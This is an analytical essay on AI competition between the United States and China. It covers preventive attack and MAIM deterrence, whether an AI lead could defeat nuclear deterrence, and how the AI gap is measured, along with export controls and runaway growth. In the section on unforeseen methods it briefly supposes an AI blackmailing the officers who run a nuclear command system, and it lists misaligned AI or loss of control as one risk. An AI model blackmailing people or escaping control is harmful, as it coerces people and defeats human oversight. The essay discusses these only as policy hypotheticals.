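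They are partly right, since a government that fears destruction will think about attacking even without a doctrine for it. But a doctrine gives armed forces a reason to plan for these attacks, practise them and argue for them in a crisis. Before 1914, European armies had detailed plans for attacking early, which left their governments less time to negotiate. The communication and inspection measures in MAIM would be useful with or without the threats.

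In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller, one of the three RAND critics, sorts the ways of averting an attack into protection, threats of retaliation and reassurance. A state that feared for its data centres could use all three at once by making the sites more resilient, threatening to retaliate for any strike and offering its rival a share of the technology. Under MAIM, the state would have to give up most of the protection.

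### Three decisions about preventive attack

A state makes a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. He gives a 60% chance that China, if it did expect this, would act forcefully enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about 25% for the whole sequence. The estimates are one researcher's guesses, and they aren't really independent because, as he notes, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back.

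A 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash examines the risks of preventive attack in an AI race. Rendall and colleagues, who cite the paper, doubt that a country would attack a nuclear power over AI research. But they think a state might take that risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. However, American officials had photographs of those missiles, and they chose a naval blockade and a bargain over an air strike.

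The United States had its best chance to stop a rival's superweapon between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had the atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, suggested in 1946 that if America were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Russell mostly wanted to threaten the Soviets with war unless they accepted international control of atomic energy, which is closer to MAIM than a surprise attack would be.

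President Truman's government never adopted these ideas. In 1947 the United States had only about a dozen bombs, and the Soviet army could have answered an attack by overrunning much of Western Europe. Many Americans thought that starting such a war would be wrong. Officials also overestimated how much time they had. American intelligence considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the first test came in August 1949.

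In July 1963, President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether the Soviet Union would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wasn't interested. A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb would do little to change the balance of power. American officials also couldn't be sure they knew about every important site, and a strike would probably have delayed the programme by only a few years. In September 1964, President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its bomb a month later.

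On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor near Baghdad, before it started operating. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was fighting Iran, so it could do little in return. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. The raid's long-term effect is still disputed. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that it led Saddam Hussein to start a larger and more secret weapons programme, which was making progress until the Gulf War of 1991.

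Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. But Iran has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and neither did Iraq when it was attacked in 1981. China and the United States both have them, which makes their rivalry much more like the cases where leaders considered an attack and rejected it. Those cases may understate the danger of an attack over AI. Most American officials thought they could live with a Soviet or Chinese bomb. Fewer would accept a rival's superintelligence if they believed it could disarm their country.

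### When an attack pays

A simple formula brings these considerations together. Let k be the chance that an attack works, q the chance that the rival would otherwise gain a decisive advantage, L the loss if it does, and c the cost of attacking. An attack pays when

kqL > c

If k is 0.3, q is 0.2 and L is 100, the left side is 6, so the attack is worthwhile only if its expected downside, including the risk of retaliation, is below 6. If nuclear war counts as a loss of 200, a 3% chance of causing one cancels the whole benefit. Covert sabotage might have only a 10% chance of working, which lowers the benefit to 2, but it could still be worthwhile if the attacker expected to stay hidden. This is one reason to expect sabotage long before missile strikes.

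Attacks can also happen without deterring anyone. In the earlier example, a 30% chance of successful sabotage was far too low to make a government give up its project, but it can be enough to make its rival attack if the attack costs less than 6. The result would be continual sabotage and continued racing, much as in the war games that Abecassis describes.

How long the rival's dominance would last makes a large difference to L. Suppose each year under a dominant rival costs 5, and a government gives each year 95% of the weight of the year before, as in the earlier example of what a lead is worth. With k and q unchanged:

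| Expected length of the rival's dominance | Loss (L) | An attack pays if its cost is below |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 9.75 | 0.6 |
| Indefinite, with a 10% chance of ending each year | 34.5 | 2.1 |
| Ten years | 40.1 | 2.4 |
| Permanent | 100 | 6 |

A government that expects permanent domination should therefore accept about ten times as much risk of nuclear war as one that expects two bad years. The leading state's decision also depends on how long it expects its advantage to last. If a project costs 5 and has a 20% chance of success, a temporary advantage worth 9.75 wouldn't justify it, because the expected gain is less than 2, but a permanent advantage worth 100 would, because the expected gain is 20. So when both governments believe that dominance would be permanent, the leader has more reason to seek it and its rival has more reason to attack.

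The calculation treats an attack as either a success or a failure, but many attacks would only cause a delay. In this example, delaying permanent domination by two years saves 9.75, so an attack that achieved only this delay would be worthwhile only if the attacker's losses from it were less than 0.6. The delay would be worth more if the attacker could use it to catch up or to negotiate from a stronger position.

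The weaker state's nuclear weapons also affect L. If the state were confident that its weapons would still deter an invasion, even a very long American lead in AI would threaten its influence more than its survival, so few attacks would be worthwhile.

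## Whether AI could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent

A country with much better AI than its rivals would still struggle to coerce a rival that could destroy its cities in reply. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, treat whether nuclear deterrence survives as a more important question than who builds AGI first. Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. The nuclear powers spread their weapons among some mix of submarines, silos, aircraft and mobile launchers so that some will survive. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome this deterrent, but James Fearon, the political scientist who explained the commitment problem, thinks that is very unlikely.

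### What nuclear weapons protect

Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that a nuclear state can devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. The vastly larger American arsenal hasn't persuaded it to give them up.

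Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, in which size and strength count most. A nuclear crisis is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. A government fighting for its survival will usually care more than the one trying to remove it. To avoid such a contest, a state with better AI would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's weapons before launch or stop nearly all of them afterwards.

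### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the 80,000 Hours podcast that they can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for them.

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large AI lead could make known search methods cheap enough to use everywhere. Radar satellites can't see through water, but in some conditions they can detect the wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface. A large fleet of satellites could search the oceans, and underwater drones could follow any submarines they found. The same satellites could look for mobile launchers on land. Underwater drones can't yet work well enough on their own, but Pimpale expects AI to improve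 them.

Pruet and colleagues also describe how AI might help scientists find superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic sensors practical at sea. Nobody has confirmed such a breakthrough. Anne Neuberger, a former American deputy national security adviser, warned Pruet's group that enemies could also use AI to find American forces from patterns in how those forces operate.

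Randomness is a good defence against an AI that looks for patterns. Fearon points out that no AI can predict which plan a general will choose if he privately tosses a coin, and a submarine captain could choose a patrol route in the same way. Random routes don't protect a submarine that a sensor has already found, so Fearon also suggests decoys and better hiding places. He credits a colleague with the idea that the United States, Russia and China could each keep missile submarines in a large lake of their own, beyond the reach of enemy submarine hunters.

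His broader objection is that a disarming strike needs thousands of things to go right at about the same time, and nobody can rehearse it. If an attack had 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9% of the time, all of them would work only 37% of the time. At 99.99% each, the figure rises to 90%. AI could make each step more reliable, and a good plan would include backups. But the attacker would know these percentages only from simulations, so a president would have to risk losing cities based on unverified estimates.

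Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose 2023 book Fearon draws on, goes further, arguing that the attacker would have to combine data from many kinds of sensors into one reliable picture and that no computer could do this well enough. This claim seems too strong, because a problem that is impossible to solve perfectly in its hardest cases can still have good approximate solutions. An approximation would have to be extremely good, though, because a single missed submarine could destroy many cities.

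### Missile defence

Missile defence has mostly failed because it costs too much. Pimpale gives the example of a $1 million missile that takes a $10 million interceptor to stop. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, defence would cost less than attack. A country might then put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit, as the United States considered doing in the 1980s, to stop the missiles that its first strike had missed.

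The figures don't quite support this conclusion. Pimpale predicts that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build. That would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile, but his example requires it to become a hundred times cheaper. He supports the prediction with the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 50% to 70% of their money on research and office work. If AI did all of this work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Pimpale expects further savings on factory engineering, components and the defence industry's heavy paperwork. These might close the gap, but he would need to show that they are very large.

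A rival could also make its weapons harder to intercept. Fearon mentions missiles that change course unpredictably, large numbers of cheap decoys and ways of delivering a bomb without missiles, such as smuggling. Pimpale replies that the country behind in AI would have to pay the old prices for these measures, while AI would lower the leader's costs. That is a real disadvantage, but the rival keeps its deterrent if even one way of delivering a bomb still works.

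### How many warheads would get through

Even an extremely good first strike and missile defence can leave a serious risk of retaliation. Suppose a country has 600 warheads, a first strike destroys 95% of them, and missile defences stop 95% of the remaining 30. On average, 1.5 warheads would still arrive.

If a is the share that the strike destroys, d the share of the rest that the defence stops and N the number of warheads, the chance that at least one arrives is

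1 − [1 − (1 − a)(1 − d)]^N

| Destroyed by the strike | Survivors stopped by the defence | Average number arriving, out of 600 | Chance that at least one arrives, out of 600 | Same chance, out of 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 6 | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 95% | 95% | 1.5 | 78% | 98% |
| 99% | 95% | 0.3 | 26% | 53% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.06 | 6% | 14% |

An attacker whose strike and defence each improved from 95% to 99% effective would cut the number of arriving warheads by a factor of 25. Its rival would then need 15,000 warheads to get back to a 78% chance of landing at least one. The rival would do better to develop a new kind of weapon that both the strike and the defence would miss.

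The formula assumes that each warhead's fate is independent of the others, but real failures often come in groups. Suppose that instead of letting through one warhead in twenty, the defence has a 5% chance of failing completely because of a software flaw. The average number that get through is still 1.5, but there is a 95% chance that none do and a 5% chance that about 30 do. A leader might accept the risk with one of these defences and not the other. Since nobody can test a national missile defence against a full-scale attack, the leader wouldn't know which kind the country had.

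Pimpale argues that more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, so that a disarming strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. This would weaken a moral restraint on leaders, but they would still have to fear retaliation. Fearon doubts that a government would often find a planned first strike worth the risk. He worries more about a crisis in which each side thinks the other is about to attack. Striking first, even with a 6% chance of losing a city, could then look better than waiting.

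### Disrupting command systems

An attacker might also try to block the order to retaliate. The hacking results of 2026 make this easier to imagine, although AISI's test network was nothing like a nuclear command system. Fearon suggests keeping command systems strictly separate from other networks and protecting radio messages with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. He also points out that a disruption is temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the other side restored its communications.

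Even Pimpale, who is far more worried about deterrence, thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack a launch-on-warning system outright. These systems let a country fire back when its sensors detect an attack, before any warhead has exploded. He thinks AI could find software flaws that an attacker could use to delay a warning or make officials doubt it. Some missiles launched from submarines near a coast could arrive in about ten minutes, so even a short delay could allow a country's silos to be destroyed before it launches the missiles in them.

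The crew of a missile submarine at sea does not have to retaliate immediately. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack has destroyed the government, so their crews could retaliate even if they could no longer receive orders from London. But a mistaken or disobedient crew could do more damage if its weapons depend less on orders from the capital.

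Another protection against mistakes is to require that a person make the final decision. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls this principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on a definition and have no way to hold each other to it. A president with five minutes to act on an AI system's warning might approve a launch without being able to question the warning.

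### Pressure that stays below the nuclear threshold

A state could apply pressure that never justifies a nuclear response, without attacking its rival's nuclear weapons. Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, lists four capabilities that enthusiasts expect AGI to bring. Two are military: unstoppable attacks and a defence against nuclear missiles. The other two are explosive economic growth and tools for manipulating a rival's political system. Mueller is certain that some attacks would be too small or ambiguous to provoke a nuclear response, but neither side can be sure where the limit lies. A government is very unlikely to start a nuclear war over one lost export market or one unexplained power cut, and a patient rival could inflict many of them.

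Fearon replies that a nuclear state can always raise the risk of war to protect its vital interests. That works best against a clear demand or an invasion. A nuclear arsenal seems to be much less useful for keeping a government from collapsing. The Soviet Union had more nuclear warheads than any other country when it broke up in 1991, but they were no help against economic failure and political revolt.

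It is less clear that a state could use AI to cause such a collapse on purpose. Fearon thinks it fanciful that AI propaganda could make most of a population believe whatever the AI's owner wanted. He expects it to produce more division and distrust instead. This could badly weaken a rival without giving anyone control over it, and political chaos in a country with nuclear weapons would be dangerous for everyone.

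CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, puts military power in a wider setting. It describes five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- misaligned AI or loss of control on a large scale
- the political effects that follow from the rest

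Nuclear weapons mainly counter the third item. But CNAS also argues that AGI wouldn't automatically bring dominance. It would have to do specific useful jobs more cheaply than the alternatives, which might sometimes prove unworkable. The fourth item could even weaken the first country to build AGI.

Pruet and colleagues divide the subject into the use of force, the resources behind national power, and a state's ability to understand its rivals. Computing power might become one of those vital resources. They ask whether a country with ten times as much of it could make scientific discoveries decisively faster, and propose measuring how quickly each government could redirect its computers in an emergency. If one country's AI could reliably plan ten moves ahead and its rival's only six, the first country could also set traps, by offering a deal or leaving a position open that looked attractive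 until the seventh move. It might win many disputes this way without any of them being serious enough to justify a nuclear threat.

Fearon is sceptical about long-range prediction because whether two countries will go to war in a given year depends on a huge number of small events, and no computer will have all the information. But setting a trap in a trade negotiation takes much less foresight than predicting a war. He also accepts that better targeting could help a country win limited territory, for example by letting China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. An AI lead could therefore change who wins important conflicts even if both governments remained safe from invasion.

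### Methods that nobody has thought of

These countermeasures address methods of attack people can already imagine, and a superintelligence might find others. Fearon calls this objection "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If a country disconnects its command system from outside networks, someone can suppose the AI will blackmail the officers who run it. If the country hides bombs abroad to get around a perfect missile defence, someone can suppose the AI will find them. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that can control people's minds, but doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among anyone's five biggest problems.

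He thinks such unlimited assumptions are also a bad reason to race. If AI could do anything that physics allows, no law or court could restrain the leaders who controlled it. A sensible government would try to stop all such work everywhere, including its own.

Fearon's argument against racing is strong, but it doesn't show that deterrence would survive, because people have been badly wrong about what science would produce. Pruet and colleagues note that quantum algorithms for breaking codes, the gene-editing tool CRISPR and capable generative AI all came as surprises. An expert who listed the obstacles to any of these beforehand might have sounded as convincing as Fearon does now.

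Fearon's better reply is that turning an idea into a weapon takes time. Even if an AI designed a perfect submarine detector, the AI's owner would have to build thousands of them and put them in the ocean, and rivals might notice. Surprise is easier to imagine with hacking or deception, which need much less equipment, but a country can often recover from those.

Countermeasures are slow too. A new class of submarine takes many years to build, and a state that waits for proof of a rival's breakthrough may start too late. Pimpale thinks the lagging state can close the gap only if it acts early, so the speed of AI progress matters a great deal. If the leader's advantage grows over ten or fifteen years, the historical record supports Fearon. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* notes that two leading scholars warned in 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending,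 and repeated the warning seventeen years later. Russia and China have since built new missiles and submarines, and nobody has attempted a disarming strike. If the leader could fit ten years of military research and production into one, its rivals might not have time to respond with new weapons of their own.

### The danger of a mistaken fear

Brundage shares Mueller's worry that a state might attack because it wrongly believes a rival could soon disarm it, and he thinks the pace of AI adds to the danger. The Cold War powers had years to develop hotlines and habits of talking to each other, but AI could change the situation in weeks or months.

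Kreps also blames uncertainty, but she thinks AGI could reduce it. Before imposing a blockade or new sanctions, a government could use AI to simulate how a rival would interpret them. Countries could build their own simulations to shared standards without revealing their secrets. This might prevent some misunderstandings, but the simulations wouldn't show whether a rival's secret programme to track submarines worked.

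Intelligence agencies may not be able to tell how far a rival's AI has advanced. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how aircraft with paper filters picked up radioactive traces of a secret Soviet nuclear test. AI progress leaves no such trace in the air. The Soviet satellite Sputnik surprised Americans in 1957, and the low cost of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models later surprised them too.

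Pimpale expects frightened governments to react before anyone has finished the satellites and interceptors he describes. They might build more warheads, threaten each other's satellites and chip factories, and rely more on launch on warning. Launch on warning is especially dangerous because sensors can be wrong. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this to be a false alarm. A government that expected AI-guided weapons to destroy its forces within minutes would have less time to make such a judgement.

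Fear could also lead governments to put AI into these systems too soon. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that beliefs about technological progress affect how much risk countries will accept when they add AI to their nuclear forces. Mueller therefore advises whichever country is ahead not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its military. The American government may find this advice hard to follow, since AI companies attract investment by making large claims and get more attention on the subject than officials do.

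Russia's reaction to American missile defence shows that a state may respond to a threat before it arrives. The United States has only a few dozen interceptors designed to stop intercontinental missiles, far too few to block a large Russian attack. Yet Fearon reports that the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and worries about American missile defence seem to have helped persuade Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances by itself and that no missile defence could stop.

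## Whether a lead in AI could be made permanent

Even a country that could overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons would then have to stay ahead of those rivals. The United States faced this problem during its atomic monopoly, and its officials disagreed about how long the monopoly would last.

### The American atomic monopoly

In September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, warned the secretary of war that any country with good scientists and engineers could catch up on the atomic bomb in three or four years. General Groves thought the Soviet Union might need twenty. He had helped set up a British-American trust that bought most of the world's known high-grade uranium, and he doubted that Soviet industry could do the other work a bomb required. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, close to what Bush and Conant had predicted.

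Groves's uranium plan failed because the Soviet Union mined poorer ore in Central Asia, Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany, often with forced labour. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb, also gave Soviet spies a detailed description of it, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. A few days after Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, which described the general methods that had worked. But the historian David Holloway concluded in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. Mateusz points out that the American success drove the Soviet Union to build its own arsenal. Soviet work had started on a small scale in 1943, but Stalin made it an emergency programme only after Hiroshima.

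The monopoly also gave the United States less power than some officials expected. In September 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to bargain with, but the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about it and conceded nothing. In 1948, Soviet-backed communists took over Czechoslovakia, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin. The United States had about fifty bombs by then, but it supplied the city by air because hardly anyone thought road access to Berlin was worth an atomic war. The United States could have made the monopoly last only by putting inspectors inside the Soviet Union or destroying Soviet laboratories. The Soviet Union rejected the control proposals of 1946, and Truman didn't want a preventive war.

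The United States stayed ahead in nuclear weapons long after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, but the lead no longer mattered much. In 1962 it had more than seven times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, yet President Kennedy still had to worry about the few that might reach American cities. AI could be different, because a year-old AI system may be useless against a new one, while an old atomic bomb can still destroy a city. The end of the American atomic monopoly is therefore good evidence that rivals catch up, but weaker evidence that a rival would be safe once it had mostly caught up.

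### How far ahead the United States is in AI

Several organisations measure the gap between American and Chinese AI, but they don't all measure the same thing. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index and uses it to calculate how many months Chinese models are behind American ones. It separately compares open-weight models with closed ones, which developers keep on their own servers. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but some Chinese models are closed, so the two comparisons can give different results.

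Governments run their own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking, and both open-weight models it tested are Chinese. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro on hacking, programming, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. In July, CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, compares scores on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

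| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | American and Chinese models since 2023, general ability | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Closed and open-weight models, January to May 2026, general ability | 4 months on average, or 8 index points |
| AISI | Closed models and two Chinese open-weight models, mid-2026, hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
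| CAISI | American models and DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026, five subjects | About 8 months |
| CAISI | American models and GLM-5.2, June 2026, general ability | About 6 months |
| Stanford HAI | Best American and best Chinese model, March 2026, users' votes | 39 points, or 2.7% |

Stanford's 2.7% sounds like almost nothing, but a percentage of an Arena score doesn't mean much. The scores work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two players matters. A model that is d points ahead should win a share of the votes equal to

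1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 39-point lead on Arena means winning about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every score would change no votes, but it would shrink the lead in percentage terms from 2.7% to 1.6%. According to Fortune (2026), the American lead was more than 300 points in May 2023. A lead of that size means winning about 85% of the time. The lead had fallen to 5 points by February 2025 and has grown a little since. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that companies can tune their models to do well on Arena.

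Percentages on other tests are just as easy to misread. In October 2026, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were 3% behind, compared with 15% earlier in the year. The estimate came from LiveBench, a test on which a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. A month later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* described a much wider gap on a different index, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model 47. That index had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

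Developers choose which results to publish, and this seems to greatly affect how large the gap between models appears. On DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about two months behind the best American models. CAISI picked its tests in advance, included some that developers could not train on, and found a gap of eight months. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, also finds that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large as public tests show. It adds that private testers sometimes use Chinese models through outside companies that may serve a degraded version, which would exaggerate the gap.

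Even a lag in months depends on how it is measured. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) notes that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one index, matching an American model from 3.4 months earlier. But by then the best closed model scored 60, and nobody could know how long an open model would take to match that. Similarly, Epoch AI finds that the best models gain 14 index points a year, so an 8-point gap should take about seven months to close, yet it measures the lag at four months. Progress comes in jumps, so the result depends on whether one compares a model with the next one above it, the next one below it or a smooth trend, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

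Most of this evidence fits a lag of roughly half a year. The lag may be larger in hacking, which matters most to defence ministries. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the jump that the best closed models made in April 2026. In the joint test of Kimi K3 that NIST published in July, the model performed significantly below the newest American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate that open-weight models are six to seven months behind in hacking.

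Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, thinks such numbers have little influence on American policy anyway. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how big a lead would be enough. None had a clear answer. Chinese models had been behind in one evaluation after another for a year, but people kept saying China was catching up.

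### What shrinks a lead and what preserves it

A company can give away part of its lead just by announcing a result. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in 2024, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it spent more computing power on each answer. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, argues that this alone made similar systems much easier to build. As with the Smyth Report, knowing that a method works saves a rival from wasting time on methods that don't. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model about four months after OpenAI's preview of o1.

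Selling access to a model also exposes it to distillation, in which rivals train their own models on its outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weaker at hacking than at other things. Developers can make such copying harder. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic strengthened its defences in October 2026, and American companies increasingly hide the reasoning their models go through before answering. Several leading Chinese companies deny that copying explains their progress.

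Spies can take what companies don't publish or sell, and Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage in AI short-lived. People also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Tsien Hsue-shen, a Chinese engineer who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his American security clearance in 1950 on suspicion of communism. He returned to China in 1955 and led its missile programme.

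These leaks might slow down once AI does most AI research. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of Forethought's essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argues that no human would then know the important secrets, so there would be nobody to bribe or hire away. A leader with better AI should also be better at keeping hackers out. But automation would make a single successful theft more valuable, because a thief who stole the weights of an AI researcher would have the researcher as well, and wouldn't need to find people who could use the stolen work, as someone stealing a design from a human team would.

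The thief would still need chips to run the model, and computing power is much harder to steal than knowledge. If two countries have the same model but one has ten times as many chips, it can run ten times as many copies. The measures above would miss this advantage because they test only how good a model is. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford figures cited in CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*. Chinese government funds make the true difference smaller. China leads in other things a long contest might require, such as industrial robots, installing 54% of the world's new ones in 2024.

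### Whether export controls have widened the gap

The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022. If the controls worked as their supporters hoped, Chinese models should have fallen further behind as training came to need more chips, but this hasn't clearly happened. Epoch estimates an average lag of seven months since 2023, and CAISI measured a lag of around eight. Critics can argue that the controls achieved little, while supporters can argue that China would have caught up without them, since it has plenty of engineers and electricity. The steady gap is consistent with both views because nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls.

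More direct evidence comes from late 2026, after the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware relays a Reuters report that Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had delayed new models because it had fewer advanced chips. The account is second-hand, but it connects the rules to a specific delay at one company. Tom's Hardware estimates that the lag could grow from between three and six months to about nine. But that estimate also assumes that American companies get better at stopping Chinese ones from copying their models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the controls.

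The Bloomberg analyst quoted in The Business Times draws the opposite conclusion. He sees the narrow gap on LiveBench as a reason to doubt the controls, since Chinese researchers have learned to make their models run well on Chinese chips. He may be right that the controls can't stop China from building good models, but the controls could still limit how many copies China can run, which LiveBench doesn't measure.

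Controls on chips resemble Groves's attempt to buy up uranium, and they could fail for the same reason. DeepSeek is already moving its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. Advanced chips are much harder to make than uranium is to mine, so this substitution could take longer, but the controls give China a strong reason to pay for it. The evidence so far suggests that the controls may extend a lead by some months, but gives no reason to think they could preserve one indefinitely.

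### What an intelligence explosion would do to a short lead

A few months can matter much more if AI improves faster. If capability doubles every D months and the rival is L months behind on the same path, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/D)

If AI capability doubles every four months, a leader four months ahead is twice as capable as its rival. If an intelligence explosion cut the doubling time to one month, the same four-month lead would make the leader sixteen times as capable.

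| Rival's lag | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 3.4 times | 128 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 4,096 times |

There are already signs of a milder speed-up. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. At the newer rate, a four-month lag means the leader's AI can complete hacking tasks 1.8 times as long as its rival's can. The leader's advantage in power could be larger or smaller than that, because a model that can work alone for twice as long might break into many more networks or only a few more.

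The large ratios also last only as long as the explosion does. If the leader's AI stops improving, perhaps because it has run out of chips or of things to discover, a rival on the same path reaches the same level L months later. A country sixteen times ahead could then lose its lead in four months. To make the advantage last, it would have to use those four months to stop the rival's progress, or its AI would have to keep improving rapidly for years.

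A state that leads in AI may not have time to do much with its lead, because its new designs would still have to be built. If a weapon takes six years to design and four to test and build, AI that did all the design work instantly would cut the programme from ten years to four. That is a big improvement, but the programme would be only two and a half times as fast, however clever the AI was. Robots could speed up the building too, but people would first have to build the robots.

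### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also gain a permanent advantage through economic growth, without attacking or threatening anyone. Forethought's argument starts from the fact that economies today grow roughly exponentially, so that a country with a larger economy doesn't automatically grow faster. If AI and robots could do all work, a country could spend its output on making more workers, who would produce more output and so more workers again. The growth rate itself would then rise with the size of the economy. In the simple equation that Forethought uses, output after t years is

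Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start and k is a constant. Take one economy of 100 and another of 50, with k at 0.0005, so that the larger one starts out growing at 5% a year and the smaller at 2.5%. After ten years they have reached 200 and 67, so the larger is three times the size of the smaller. After fifteen years it is five times the size, and after nineteen years 21 times. The equation would make the larger economy infinite in year twenty, so something physical would have to slow it down first.

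Trade can make a lead harder to keep, because countries that trade freely grow somewhat like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the other three quarters could outgrow it by trading with each other. Forethought therefore thinks that a country would need more than half of world output before it could keep outgrowing the rest. An early lead in AI might give a country that share. Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought suggests that a similar rise could bring the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

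Ordinary exponential growth can show how fast this might happen. A country that starts with 25% of world output and grows by 30% a year, while everyone else grows by 3%, has after t years a share of

1/(1 + 3 × (1.03/1.30)^t)

If a country with a quarter of world output grew 30% a year while the rest of the world grew 3%, its share would pass half after about five years and 90% after about fourteen. Growth of 30% is about three times what China managed in its best decades. The result depends even more on how long the rest of the world stays at 3% than on whether the country can sustain 30%.

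| Years until other countries match its growth | Share at which it stops |
|---|---|
| 2 | 35% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 15 | 92% |

Even this table overstates the leader's advantage, because countries that are behind have often grown faster than the leader by adopting its technology, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. Forethought considers this the best objection to its own argument. American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An American AI might show workers in a German factory how to build better robots, and Germany would then have those robots. To prevent this, the US government would have to block many profitable sales, including those to friendly democracies. Rival AI companies would lobby against that, and foreign customers might turn to China.

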